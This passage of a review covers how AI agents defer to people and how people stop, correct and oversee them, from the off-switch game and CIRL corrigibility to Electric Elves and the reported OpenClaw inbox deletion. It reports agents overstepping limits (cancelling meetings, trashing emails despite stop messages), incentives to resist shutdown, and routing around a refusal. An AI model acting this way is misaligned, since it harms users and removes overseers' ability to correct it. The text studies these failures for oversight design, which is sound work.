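Scerri and colleagues also mention simpler rules, such as asking whenever uncertainty is high or whenever a mistake could cause significant harm. Each covers only part of the comparison. An agent that considers only uncertainty will interrupt the manager when it is unsure what to name a subfolder, and one that considers only harm will ask about a dangerous step even when the right answer is obvious. The harm rule, however, doesn't require the agent to estimate its own uncertainty accurately.

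### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied a similar comparison to a more worrying decision: whether an agent that could disable its own off switch would have a reason to leave it working. Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human, but it does not know how much a certain action is worth to her. Call that value U. The robot moves first and has three options:

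- It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action only if U is not negative. By waiting, the robot therefore keeps all the good outcomes and avoids all the bad ones. Its incentive to wait, compared with the better of its other two options, is

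Δ = the smaller of (probability of a good outcome × average gain, probability of a bad outcome × average loss).

In the example above, this incentive is the smaller of 6 and 8, which is 6. That is also the value of a perfect reviewer when consulting them has no downside. The incentive is above zero whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible, even if it is nearly certain that the action is good, so such a robot has no reason to disable its switch.

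This changes if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it has a clear task and the toddler cannot judge how well it is driving. To represent milder errors, they assume that the human allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a higher β means more random choices. If β is 10 in the worked example, she approves the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring is worth 3.4 before any cost of asking. If β is 100, the figures are 52% and 45%, deferring is worth −0.45, and the robot should do nothing instead.

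This formula makes serious mistakes rarer than trivial ones. That is doubtful for office work, where the manager may approve deleting the lease as readily as an old lunch menu if both files are called "scan". But the general result does not depend on the formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out the robot's best choice for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics.

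When people make mistakes, an agent might do better by acting on what they want than on what they say. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot which infers an imperfect human's preferences can always outperform one that follows her orders literally. But the robot does worse if it misjudges how rational she is or has a wrong model of what she cares about. The paper suggests that robots should decide intelligently when to obey, but lean towards obedience.

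### Overconfidence and the cost of asking

An overconfident agent overestimates how likely its actions are to be good, so a small penalty for asking is enough to stop it from deferring to a person. Suppose the agent in the worked example puts the chance at 99% when the true figure is 60%. It calculates that acting is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 and that a perfect reviewer would add only 0.2. If asking carries no penalty, it still asks. If asking carries a penalty of 1, it acts without asking and loses 2 on average, when asking would have gained 5 after the penalty.

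An underconfident agent is safer but less useful, because it keeps proposing actions it could have taken itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent an agent's uncertainty accurately rather than maximize it. They also found that encouraging a robot to wait reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from. This is discouraging for designers of software agents, which usually have many.

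Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, examined what happens to the off-switch result without three of its assumptions: that the game has one round, that the human is rational and that her feedback is free. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot learns a person's goals while helping her.)

Over 100 rounds, a robot might propose an action worth −1 and be told to shut off. If another action is worth +1, the robot can do more for the human by staying on and proposing that one next, so it has a reason to ignore the instruction. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the work. An approval box for the shared folder should similarly let the manager choose between "don't delete these files" and "stop the whole job".

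The assumptions about error and the effort of answering are harder to fix together. People judge long plans badly, so an agent could ask about one small step at a time, but then it would ask constantly, like a household robot that requests permission before picking up each mug. Larger questions take less of a person's time in total but are more likely to get a wrong answer. The manager can easily judge whether to delete one file, but she will not do it 412 times, and she would find it difficult to judge a cleaning policy instead.

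### When each side knows something different

The human in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives both the human and the robot private information. In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code that works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code yields a payoff of 0.

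| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1, because the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 refuses because they expect an average payoff of −1 from approving, while a user with version 2.0 expects +2 and approves. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

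The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user's answers stay the same, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking the user, even though the user is rational, shares its goal and can be consulted without penalty.

This happens because she has to answer without knowing what kind of code it is. If the assistant could tell her, she would approve only the matching combinations, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. An agent that writes sentences can often communicate nearly everything it has observed, but a person has to take the time to read them.

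Even a partial improvement in the user's knowledge can mean that the assistant should ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both types of code if the user knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the whole number, the best policy is to ask about only one type, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it works with its user.

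People also have to understand why an agent is asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, the agent can either act or ask. The person can examine a request or trust the agent and let it continue.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses this set-up to show how asking can become pointless. A warehouse robot about to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed detects that a bracket has partly collapsed. The operator cannot see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. She values a safe retrieval at 430 and a hazardous one at −840. Her expected value from the retrieval is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the retrieval will probably bring down the stack.

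If she and the robot both treated a request as a warning, she would stop the robot, and asking would be worthwhile. Tong describes a software equivalent, in which a chief executive without technical training supervises a coding agent that has found a hidden bug.

The robot in this model cannot cancel its own proposal or mention the bracket. A language-model agent can do both, so a request that gives the reason would prevent the accident. But many approval boxes look the same whatever the risk, so a person who sees one learns as little as the warehouse operator does.

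### Electric Elves: office agents that passed control back and forth

The models so far assume that an agent defers by asking a person one question and getting one answer, but people are sometimes away from their desks. Scerri and colleagues learned how much this matters from Electric Elves, a system that assisted their research group at the University of Southern California in 2000.

Each user had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It rescheduled meetings when its user was late, ordered lunch and helped to find speakers for research meetings. It reached its user through a workstation or a mobile device and tracked her location partly by GPS. The hardest judgment it regularly had to make was whether she would get to a meeting on time. She could usually predict this better than Friday could, but frequent questions would annoy her, and her colleagues might be kept waiting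 in the meeting room until she replied.

In the first version, Friday learned rules from its user's choices. It recorded about a dozen facts about each decision, asked what the user wanted to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, one for choosing an action and one for choosing whether to ask.

Early tests went well. But when the rules told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues wasted their time in the meeting room. The researchers then had it act alone if nobody replied within five minutes. This helped, but some serious errors followed:

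- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

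The time limit ended the waiting but returned the decision to an agent that was still not competent to make it. The rules also did not account for how serious a mistake would be, and they treated each five-minute delay as a new decision. Scerri and colleagues note that the learning program might eventually have found better rules, but only with a very large amount of training data.

They replaced the rules with what they call transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is a planned sequence in which control can pass back and forth between the agent and the user. It can also include steps that allow more time for a decision, such as postponing the meeting. For example, Friday could ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if she did not reply, ask again, and finally decide for itself.

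To compare strategies, the researchers calculated the expected utility of each. If the agent asks a person and takes the decision back at time T, the formula is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_person(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)].

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision, and W is the loss from having waited that long. The integral covers cases where the person replies in time, and the last term covers cases where she doesn't. Postponing the meeting causes a separate loss, but it reduces W for a while.

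Suppose the user's decision is worth 10, Friday's is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that she replies within five minutes. Her colleagues' wait subtracts 2 if she replies and 5 if she does not. Asking first is then worth 0.5 × (10 − 2) + 0.5 × (4 − 5) = 3.5, which is less than the 4 that Friday gets by deciding immediately. Now suppose Friday can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes so that nobody has to wait. Postponing subtracts 1, and the chance of a reply in that time is 80%. Postponing and asking is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 7.8.

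Scerri and colleagues derive some general results from the formula, including that no strategy is best in every situation. An agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If the harm from waiting does not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, the agent should keep waiting. Gaining extra time is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because it makes little difference if the user is about to reply or cannot be reached.

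Their calculations for Electric Elves illustrate the last result. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at a workstation but about an hour on a mobile device.

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
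| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses are enormous because the penalty for waiting is assumed to grow exponentially, so only the ranking is meaningful. Waiting indefinitely ranks last in every case. Postponing helps very slightly when the user is in her office and does harm when she is far away.

Friday chose its strategy with a Markov decision process, a method for planning several steps ahead when the results of each step are uncertain. The penalties it used effectively ruled out postponing any meeting more than three times. Users could also set limits that Friday's calculations could not override. Some users banned it from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in certain situations.

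Ten users relied heavily on the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays by itself. The agents settled five of the seven auctions to choose a speaker, and people settled the other two, which involved unusual circumstances. The new version never repeated the serious errors, and its mistakes were usually small, such as asking a few minutes too early.

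The drawbacks were that users felt they had less privacy, and some started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late. The researchers also evaluated their own system within their own group, without a comparison group, and they admit that nobody could say objectively which decisions were best.

When the researchers raised the penalty for rescheduling in their simulations, the number of situations in which Friday asked before acting rose and then fell. If the penalty is low, Friday can reschedule without asking because a mistake matters little. If it is very high, Friday can safely rule out rescheduling. Questions are most valuable in between, where the right choice is unclear.

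### Do language-model agents ask?

Friday's designers chose in advance the four kinds of decision it could hand over, but a language-model agent has to detect for itself, during an open-ended task, that information is missing. Several benchmarks published in 2026 test this by removing information from a task and giving the agent a way to request it.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. When the models had all the facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 5–28% of the tasks, depending on the model. That range rose to 58–98% when facts were missing.

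The agents could ask questions, but they did not reliably ask the right ones. Tang and colleagues had included some facts that would change the best plan and some similarly worded facts that would not. The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that did not. The gap should be much larger for an agent that understood which facts its plan depended on. This is a serious problem for the deferral rule, because a question about an irrelevant fact takes a person's time without improving the plan.

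Models also differ greatly in how readily they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models through 100 sessions each of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude's came halfway through. In the shared folder, an agent that asked this late could have deleted 200 files before asking what "old" meant. Asking late is sometimes reasonable, since a problem such as the false dates may not be visible at the start, but the agent should still ask before doing anything irreversible.

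A low rate of asking is not always a fault. The tasks in that study come from *LHAW* (2026), which distinguishes gaps that cause failure, gaps that lead to a valid but unintended result, and harmless gaps. When models could not ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score on the incomplete code-repair tasks, succeeding in at least one of three attempts on 79% of them. Being able to ask did not raise its score, but it raised GPT-5.2's by 22 percentage points, to 91%. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of its trials but gained more per question than any other model.

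These results favour selective asking, but they do not show that models ask selectively because they know what matters. A model that rarely asks may happen to ask on tasks where the answer helps. Newer models have also replaced the ones in these two studies, so the rankings are less informative than the size of the differences.

The type of gap also matters. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares the complete version of each of 48 tasks with six versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing, and reports that different gaps harm an agent's work in different ways. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 incomplete software tasks to estimate which categories of information contribute most to success. It also considers whether users can answer an agent's questions, and warns that extra questions can waste users' effort and fill the agent's working material with irrelevant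 answers.

Developers can train agents to ask better questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for recovering missing information rather than for conversing well. In its main illustration, the agent asks the user a question after a tool call fails because a detail was missing. That failure is a convenient signal to ask, but deleting the lease would not produce one, because the tool call would succeed.

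### When the agent does not know what it is missing

The deferral rule depends on the agent's own estimates of how likely its action is to be bad, how bad it could be and how much the person's answer would help. But the agent may need to ask because the person has tacit knowledge it lacks, and without that knowledge its estimates may be wrong.

Suppose the agent has never considered that a file called "scan_0047" could have legal importance. It then gives a harmful deletion zero probability, so the rule gives the manager's judgement zero value, and the agent won't ask her even if asking would take no time or effort. It may still ask sensible questions about doubts it does have, such as whether "old" means unedited or unopened, and so appear suitably cautious. Inverse reward design has the same limitation.

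In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot has a reason to wait because it is uncertain what the person wants and considers the person's true preferences possible. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that designers should allow for errors in the first version of an advanced system and should want it to accept human redirection despite them. Gleave gives an example in a comment on the 2022 article. If a robot is certain that its user loves vanilla ice cream, a request for chocolate will not change its mind. It may explain the correction away by deciding that she is embarrassed to admit her real preference.

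A capable model can partly solve this problem by using general experience to recognize that it is probably missing something, even when it cannot say what. Even without knowing about this lease, it can know that offices often keep important documents under meaningless names. If it expects one scan in 200 to be irreplaceable, and values such a document at 10,000 times the benefit of deleting an ordinary file, the expected loss from deletion is 50 times the benefit. Under the rule, it should then open the file or ask.

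That works only if the agent applies its general knowledge at the right moment, which the agent in the fly laboratory did not do. A warning about offices in general also will not help with a custom that exists only in one office.

Designers can therefore add triggers that do not depend on the agent being unsure. The manager can require approval before any permanent deletion, just as Friday's users could require it to ask them in certain situations. The agent will ask about the lease even if it is certain that the file is worthless. It will also ask about many files that really are worthless, and each unnecessary question lengthens her queue of requests and takes some of her attention.

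An agent can sometimes finish a job without an immediate answer from a person by choosing an action that can be undone. For example, it can move old files to an archive for a year instead of deleting them, so anyone who misses a file can still get it back. However, a year may not be long enough for a lease that nobody needs until a dispute arises.

The way the agent asks can also make up for some of what it doesn't know. If it only asks "May I delete 412 old files?", the manager sees nothing she could recognise. She might spot the lease in a list that shows the first line of each scanned document, even though neither she nor the agent had thought of it beforehand. This works only if the agent shows her more than it considers relevant and she reads it.

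## How a person corrects an agent while it runs

If the manager spots the lease in the list, she still has to stop the agent from deleting it. Her options depend on where the agent is in its cycle.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which is all the text it can currently take into account, including the request, the conversation and the results of earlier steps. It then proposes a tool call, such as a command to delete a file. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats.

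A person can correct the agent by having the software hold back or cancel a tool call, or by adding text to the context. The software block works regardless of how the model interprets it, but added text works only if the model processes it in time and correctly interprets what it covers.

### Approving an action or a plan

When an agent requests approval, the loop pauses after the model proposes a tool call and before the call runs. The manager sees the proposed call, perhaps with a short explanation, and earlier work stays as it is. If she refuses, the software usually passes the refusal to the model, which then proposes something else.

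When an agent asks a manager to approve "Run cleanup.py", she sees the script's name but not the files it will delete. Even if she has read a list of those files, the folder can change while the request waits, and a script that selects its files when it runs may delete one that was not on the list. A refusal can also fail, because it may block only one call. An agent refused permission to delete a lease could instead move it to a temporary folder that empties itself overnight. The manager therefore does better to give her reason when she refuses.

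A plan review pauses the agent earlier, before it has acted. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The system asks a question if the user's task seems unclear, then lists its planned steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps or describe changes in a message, and the agent starts only when she accepts the plan. For example, if the system plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one can correct that step. A plan written as a computer program would be more flexible, but fewer users could read it.

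Mozannar and colleagues expect that an agreed plan will let people watch the work less closely. This is risky because an agent may change its plan when it meets an obstacle. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. For example, a manager who accepted "move old files to the archive" may not learn that the archive was full and that the agent deleted the largest files to make room. The software can reduce this risk by requesting her approval again whenever the plan changes significantly.

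### Interrupting and taking over

A person can interrupt an agent even when the agent does not recognise that it needs help. In Magentic-UI, the user can pause the work at any time. The interface shows the current step and its actions, and collapses the details of completed steps. Some other agents keep working while the user types, and receive the message when the current step or the whole turn ends.

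A new instruction changes what the agent does next but doesn't undo what it has already done. If a manager types "Keep anything from the landlord" while an agent is deleting files, she may save the lease, but she won't get back the landlord's letters that it deleted a minute ago. The agent also has to work out which files the instruction covers. If it keeps only files with "landlord" in the name, it will still delete a document from the landlord called "scan_0047".

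When a person takes over, she does part of the work herself. Magentic-UI shows the agent's web browser inside its own window and hands over control as soon as the user acts in it. In one of the paper's examples, an employee has the agent book a shuttle to work. She interrupts it to pick a different seat, and the agent asks her to take over again to enter her payment details. People can also take over to get past a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep programs out.

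Handing control back is risky because the agent's context still describes the page as it was before she changed it. Magentic-UI asks the user to tell the agent what she changed. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing how people and agents work together, automates this. When either side changes a shared document, the software notifies both and shows them the new version. Both sides can also send several messages in a row without waiting for a reply. But the notifications don't include the reason for a change. If the manager moves the lease to another folder, the agent can see that it has gone, but not that she wants to keep every file like it.

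### Stopping and undoing

A stop is the simplest correction to describe, but it can arrive too late. If an agent deletes files one at a time, the damage done after the first mistake is roughly

files lost = files deleted per second × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time for the stop to take effect).

Suppose the agent deletes four files per second. The manager takes 15 seconds to notice and 10 seconds to find the stop button, and the software takes another 5 seconds to respond. She loses 120 files. A button that responded faster would save at most 20 of them, but a preview of the list could save them all. If the agent deletes all 412 files with a single command, the deletion may finish before she can stop it.

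Stopping can also leave work half done. An agent that moves files between two drives may copy each one and then delete the original, so a stop in the middle leaves some files in both places. The manager then needs to know which steps finished.

A person can also undo what an agent has already done. The simplest method is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the earlier state, but this works only for things the snapshot includes. It cannot recall an email sent to a customer. It can also erase other people's work. If a colleague edits the budget after the agent starts, and the manager then restores a snapshot from before it started, she reverses the agent's changes but also loses her colleague's edits. A log that lets her reverse individual actions avoids this, provided that the agent's tools recorded them.

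### A stop that failed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, described how she lost control of OpenClaw while it was working on her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can connect to mail, calendar and other services. Yue had told it to check with her before acting. Fortune (2026) reports that she had tried it on a small "toy" inbox before giving it access to her real one.

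*When AI agents misfire*, in The Indian Express, reports that the agent announced it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue told it not to, then sent several more messages, but it went on to trash and archive hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and, Tom's Hardware reports, shut down its processes by hand.

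The approval rule failed first. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long session the software replaces older parts of the context with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was much larger than the test inbox and triggered compaction, and she said that her instruction to ask first was lost when this happened. The agent's weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox had therefore not shown whether it would follow the rule after compaction.

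The failure of the stop messages was a separate problem. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* quotes a reply on X claiming that OpenClaw aborts its work if the user sends the single word "stop". Yue's screenshots show her sending other wordings, such as "do not do that". If the reply is right, the software treated one word as a command and passed everything else to the model as conversation. A frightened user should not need to know which word works, and a stop button avoids the problem because it does not depend on wording.

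The story comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that it isn't real. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* is more cautious than the newspapers and says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails. Nobody has published a technical log that would confirm why the messages failed. OpenClaw has also changed since then, and InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists memory and security among the features that the September version altered.

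### How long a correction lasts

Yue's instruction disappeared because it existed only in the session's context. A correction can be stored in several other places, each with its own weaknesses.

| Where the correction stays | What it affects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A single step | The deletion the manager refused | The agent proposes the same deletion next week |
| The session's context | Later steps in the same run | Compaction drops it, or the session ends |
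| Stored instructions | Later sessions that load them | They become outdated, apply too widely or conflict with each other |
| Training data | Later versions of the model, possibly for many users | The change is slow, hard to trace and hard to reverse |

Stored instructions survive compaction because the software keeps them in a file outside the conversation. After the incident, OpenClaw saved such a rule, requiring it to present a plan and get Yue's explicit consent before any bulk action. But a rule in a memory file works only if the model follows it, so it is weaker than a permission setting that blocks all deletions until the user approves.

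Old entries can also cause trouble. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had searched OpenClaw's files beforehand and deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find. She did not know whether she had missed one. A user who adds corrections for months may end up with a file that nobody has read in full.

How long a correction should last depends on the reason for it. If the manager says "Not that one" because she needs a file this afternoon, the agent should forget the correction by tomorrow. If she says it because the file is a signed contract, the reason applies to every folder and ought to go into the stored instructions. The agent cannot infer her reason from the refusal alone, so it should ask how widely to apply the correction or show her the rule it is about to save.

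Training data needs the most care because one person's correction can change how the model behaves for others. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight becomes part of training. If the manager clicks "approve" 412 times without reading, she produces 412 examples of apparently correct behavior, including one for the lease.

### Learning from interventions

Researchers trained machines on human corrections before language-model agents existed. The simplest way to teach a machine by example is to record an expert and train the machine to copy her. But an expert rarely makes the machine's mistakes, so the recordings do not show how to recover from them.

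Small errors can then become large ones. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers from its first error. In a task of 100 steps, it will spend about 37 steps off course on average. If it recovered immediately after each error, the average would be one step.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The machine attempts the task, and the expert records what she would have done in each situation it gets into. The researchers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the machine and repeat. In one test, a program learned to steer in a racing game, and after 15 rounds of training it no longer fell off the track. A program trained only on the expert's own driving kept falling off.

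DAgger requires the expert to label many situations, and it lets the machine actually make mistakes, which is acceptable in a racing game but not in a folder with no backup. William Saunders and colleagues addressed the problem of real mistakes in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched a program learn Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", which the researchers had defined for each game. In Space Invaders, for example, shooting the player's own defences counted as a catastrophe. The researchers used the person's decisions to train a second program, the Blocker, which then took over from the person.

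When the catastrophes were simple, this arrangement prevented all of them and the program still learned to play. In Road Runner, where they were more complex, it prevented only some, because the program found situations in which the Blocker made mistakes. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would take too much human labour in harder environments, mainly because catastrophes are rare. If the Blocker needs 100 examples and a catastrophe threatens once in 10,000 actions, somebody has to watch a million actions, which takes about 278 hours at one second each.

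Both ideas have successors among language-model agents, although another model often replaces the human expert. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer et al., 2025) describes a method inspired by DAgger. A weaker model started on a software problem and a stronger one took over partway, so the training examples showed how to recover from situations the weaker model had reached. This improved results on SWE-bench Verified by about 13% to 14% compared with ordinary training on expert examples. Some developers also use automatic reviewers to check an agent's actions, much as the Blocker did.

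In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) used the user's corrections without retraining the model. An assistant drafts a text, the user edits it, and a language model describes the preference it infers from the edits, such as a liking for short bullet points. The assistant retrieves that description when a similar task comes up. The method reduced editing in tests on summaries and emails, but GPT-4 simulated the user. A real user could read and correct a written preference, which she cannot do with a change to a model's weights.

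An ordinary approval log contains less information than any of these methods use, because it records whether the manager accepted the agent's proposal but not what she would have done instead. Edited plans and takeovers record her alternative, so they are more useful for training, even though they take her longer.

### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest published dataset on run-time correction. It covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and the wider use of its models through its API. In Claude Code, users approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent during a turn, which starts with a user's message and ends when the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

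Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic explains the increases in both automatic approval and interruption as a change in how users oversee the agent. A new user who approves each action can reject a bad one before it happens, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, interrupting is her main way of correcting the agent during a turn.

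The shift towards automatic approval could produce the whole rise in interruptions without anybody becoming more watchful. Suppose people always interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when approval is automatic. If a fifth of sessions use automatic approval, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5%. If two-fifths do, it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9%. But 21% seems high when most turns are so short, so other causes probably contributed.

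Anthropic suggests that experienced users may interrupt more often because they have better instincts about when to step in, and because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Longer turns would also raise the rate, because each one leaves more time for an interruption. Users who gave up on the agent early are missing from the later figures, so the rise may partly reflect who stayed. The Decoder reads the results more cautiously than Anthropic does and says that experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, do not intervene much more often.

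People also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had already received enough help (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%), and 5% changed their requirements partway through.

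The agent often stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), then to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%) and seek approval (11%). This suggests that the agent can tell, to some extent, when it is unsure. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may influence when it stops.

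Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with experienced users interrupting more often, because the staff figures follow one group over time and count interventions per session rather than per turn. Better models could mean that both groups need to correct the agent less, even as experienced users rely more on interruptions than on approvals.

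Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its data show that experienced users still step in, but not whether they do so in time or how many errors they miss. Most of the evidence also comes from software development, where users can run tests and compare versions before releasing anything.

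Late correction is safest when people can reverse the agent's actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through the programming interface, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions that stopping the agent afterwards would not undo. A sensible design could require approval for irreversible actions and let most work run under observation.

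### Tests of systems built for joint work

Usage data can't show whether correction improves the result, because nobody knows how the same task would have gone without it. Shao and colleagues compared an agent working alone with one that collaborated with a person. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing tables of data. Both agents had the same tools, but the collaborative agent could also send messages or wait for its partner.

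In the first set of tests, GPT-4o stood in for the human partner. Shao and colleagues gave it hidden information about each task, such as a traveller's preferences, so that the agent had something to gain by communicating. Each team had a limited number of steps. Delivery is the share of tasks that produced a result within the limit, and quality is the average score of those results on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o also powered the agent, the results were:

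| Task | Delivery, alone | Delivery, together | Quality, alone | Quality, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 87.3% | 74.5% | 0.591 | 0.641 |
| Related work | 96.0% | 98.0% | 0.583 | 0.588 |
| Data analysis | 99.1% | 92.7% | 0.408 | 0.311 |

Human-agent teams finished fewer travel plans than agents working alone, but the plans they finished were better. If an unfinished plan scores zero, the average score is 0.52 for agents alone and 0.48 for teams. In data analysis, collaboration made both measures worse. Across their experiments, Shao and colleagues report that teams tended to produce better results when they finished. They attribute missed deadlines to poor communication and coordination. They also tested agents with an extra planning stage to decide how to respond to each notification.

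Real people then worked with the agents through a web application. They preferred the best collaborative agent's result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of comparisons for travel planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. These figures are more encouraging, but they describe only the best agent for each task, and people may like a travel plan more because they helped to make it. The simulated partner could not reproduce this effect, or the boredom and absences of real users.

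Mozannar and colleagues also used simulated users to test Magentic-UI. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and calculation, the system answered 30.3% correctly by itself. It answered 51.9% correctly when a language model played a user with extra information about each task, and it asked for help in about a tenth of the tasks. This shows that the system can use good help, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary users, who rarely have notes on how somebody else solved the problem.

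Magentic-UI's designers had no data on when the agent should interrupt its user, so they had to choose. They told it to interrupt only when it needed clarification or help, and only after its other components had failed at the step. That keeps interruptions rare, but an agent that waits for a failure would miss the lease. In Collaborative Gym's tests with real people, Shao and colleagues found that communication failures were the most common weakness, occurring in 65% of sessions. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation it was working in. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may communicate better.

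## How many errors human reviewers catch, and what helps

If an agent shows the manager the lease before deleting it, she can save it, but only if she notices it. The deferral formula accounts for this with the reviewer's chance of approving a bad action. Researchers measured that chance in several ways in 2026, and their results differ widely.

### A dangerous command in a coding session

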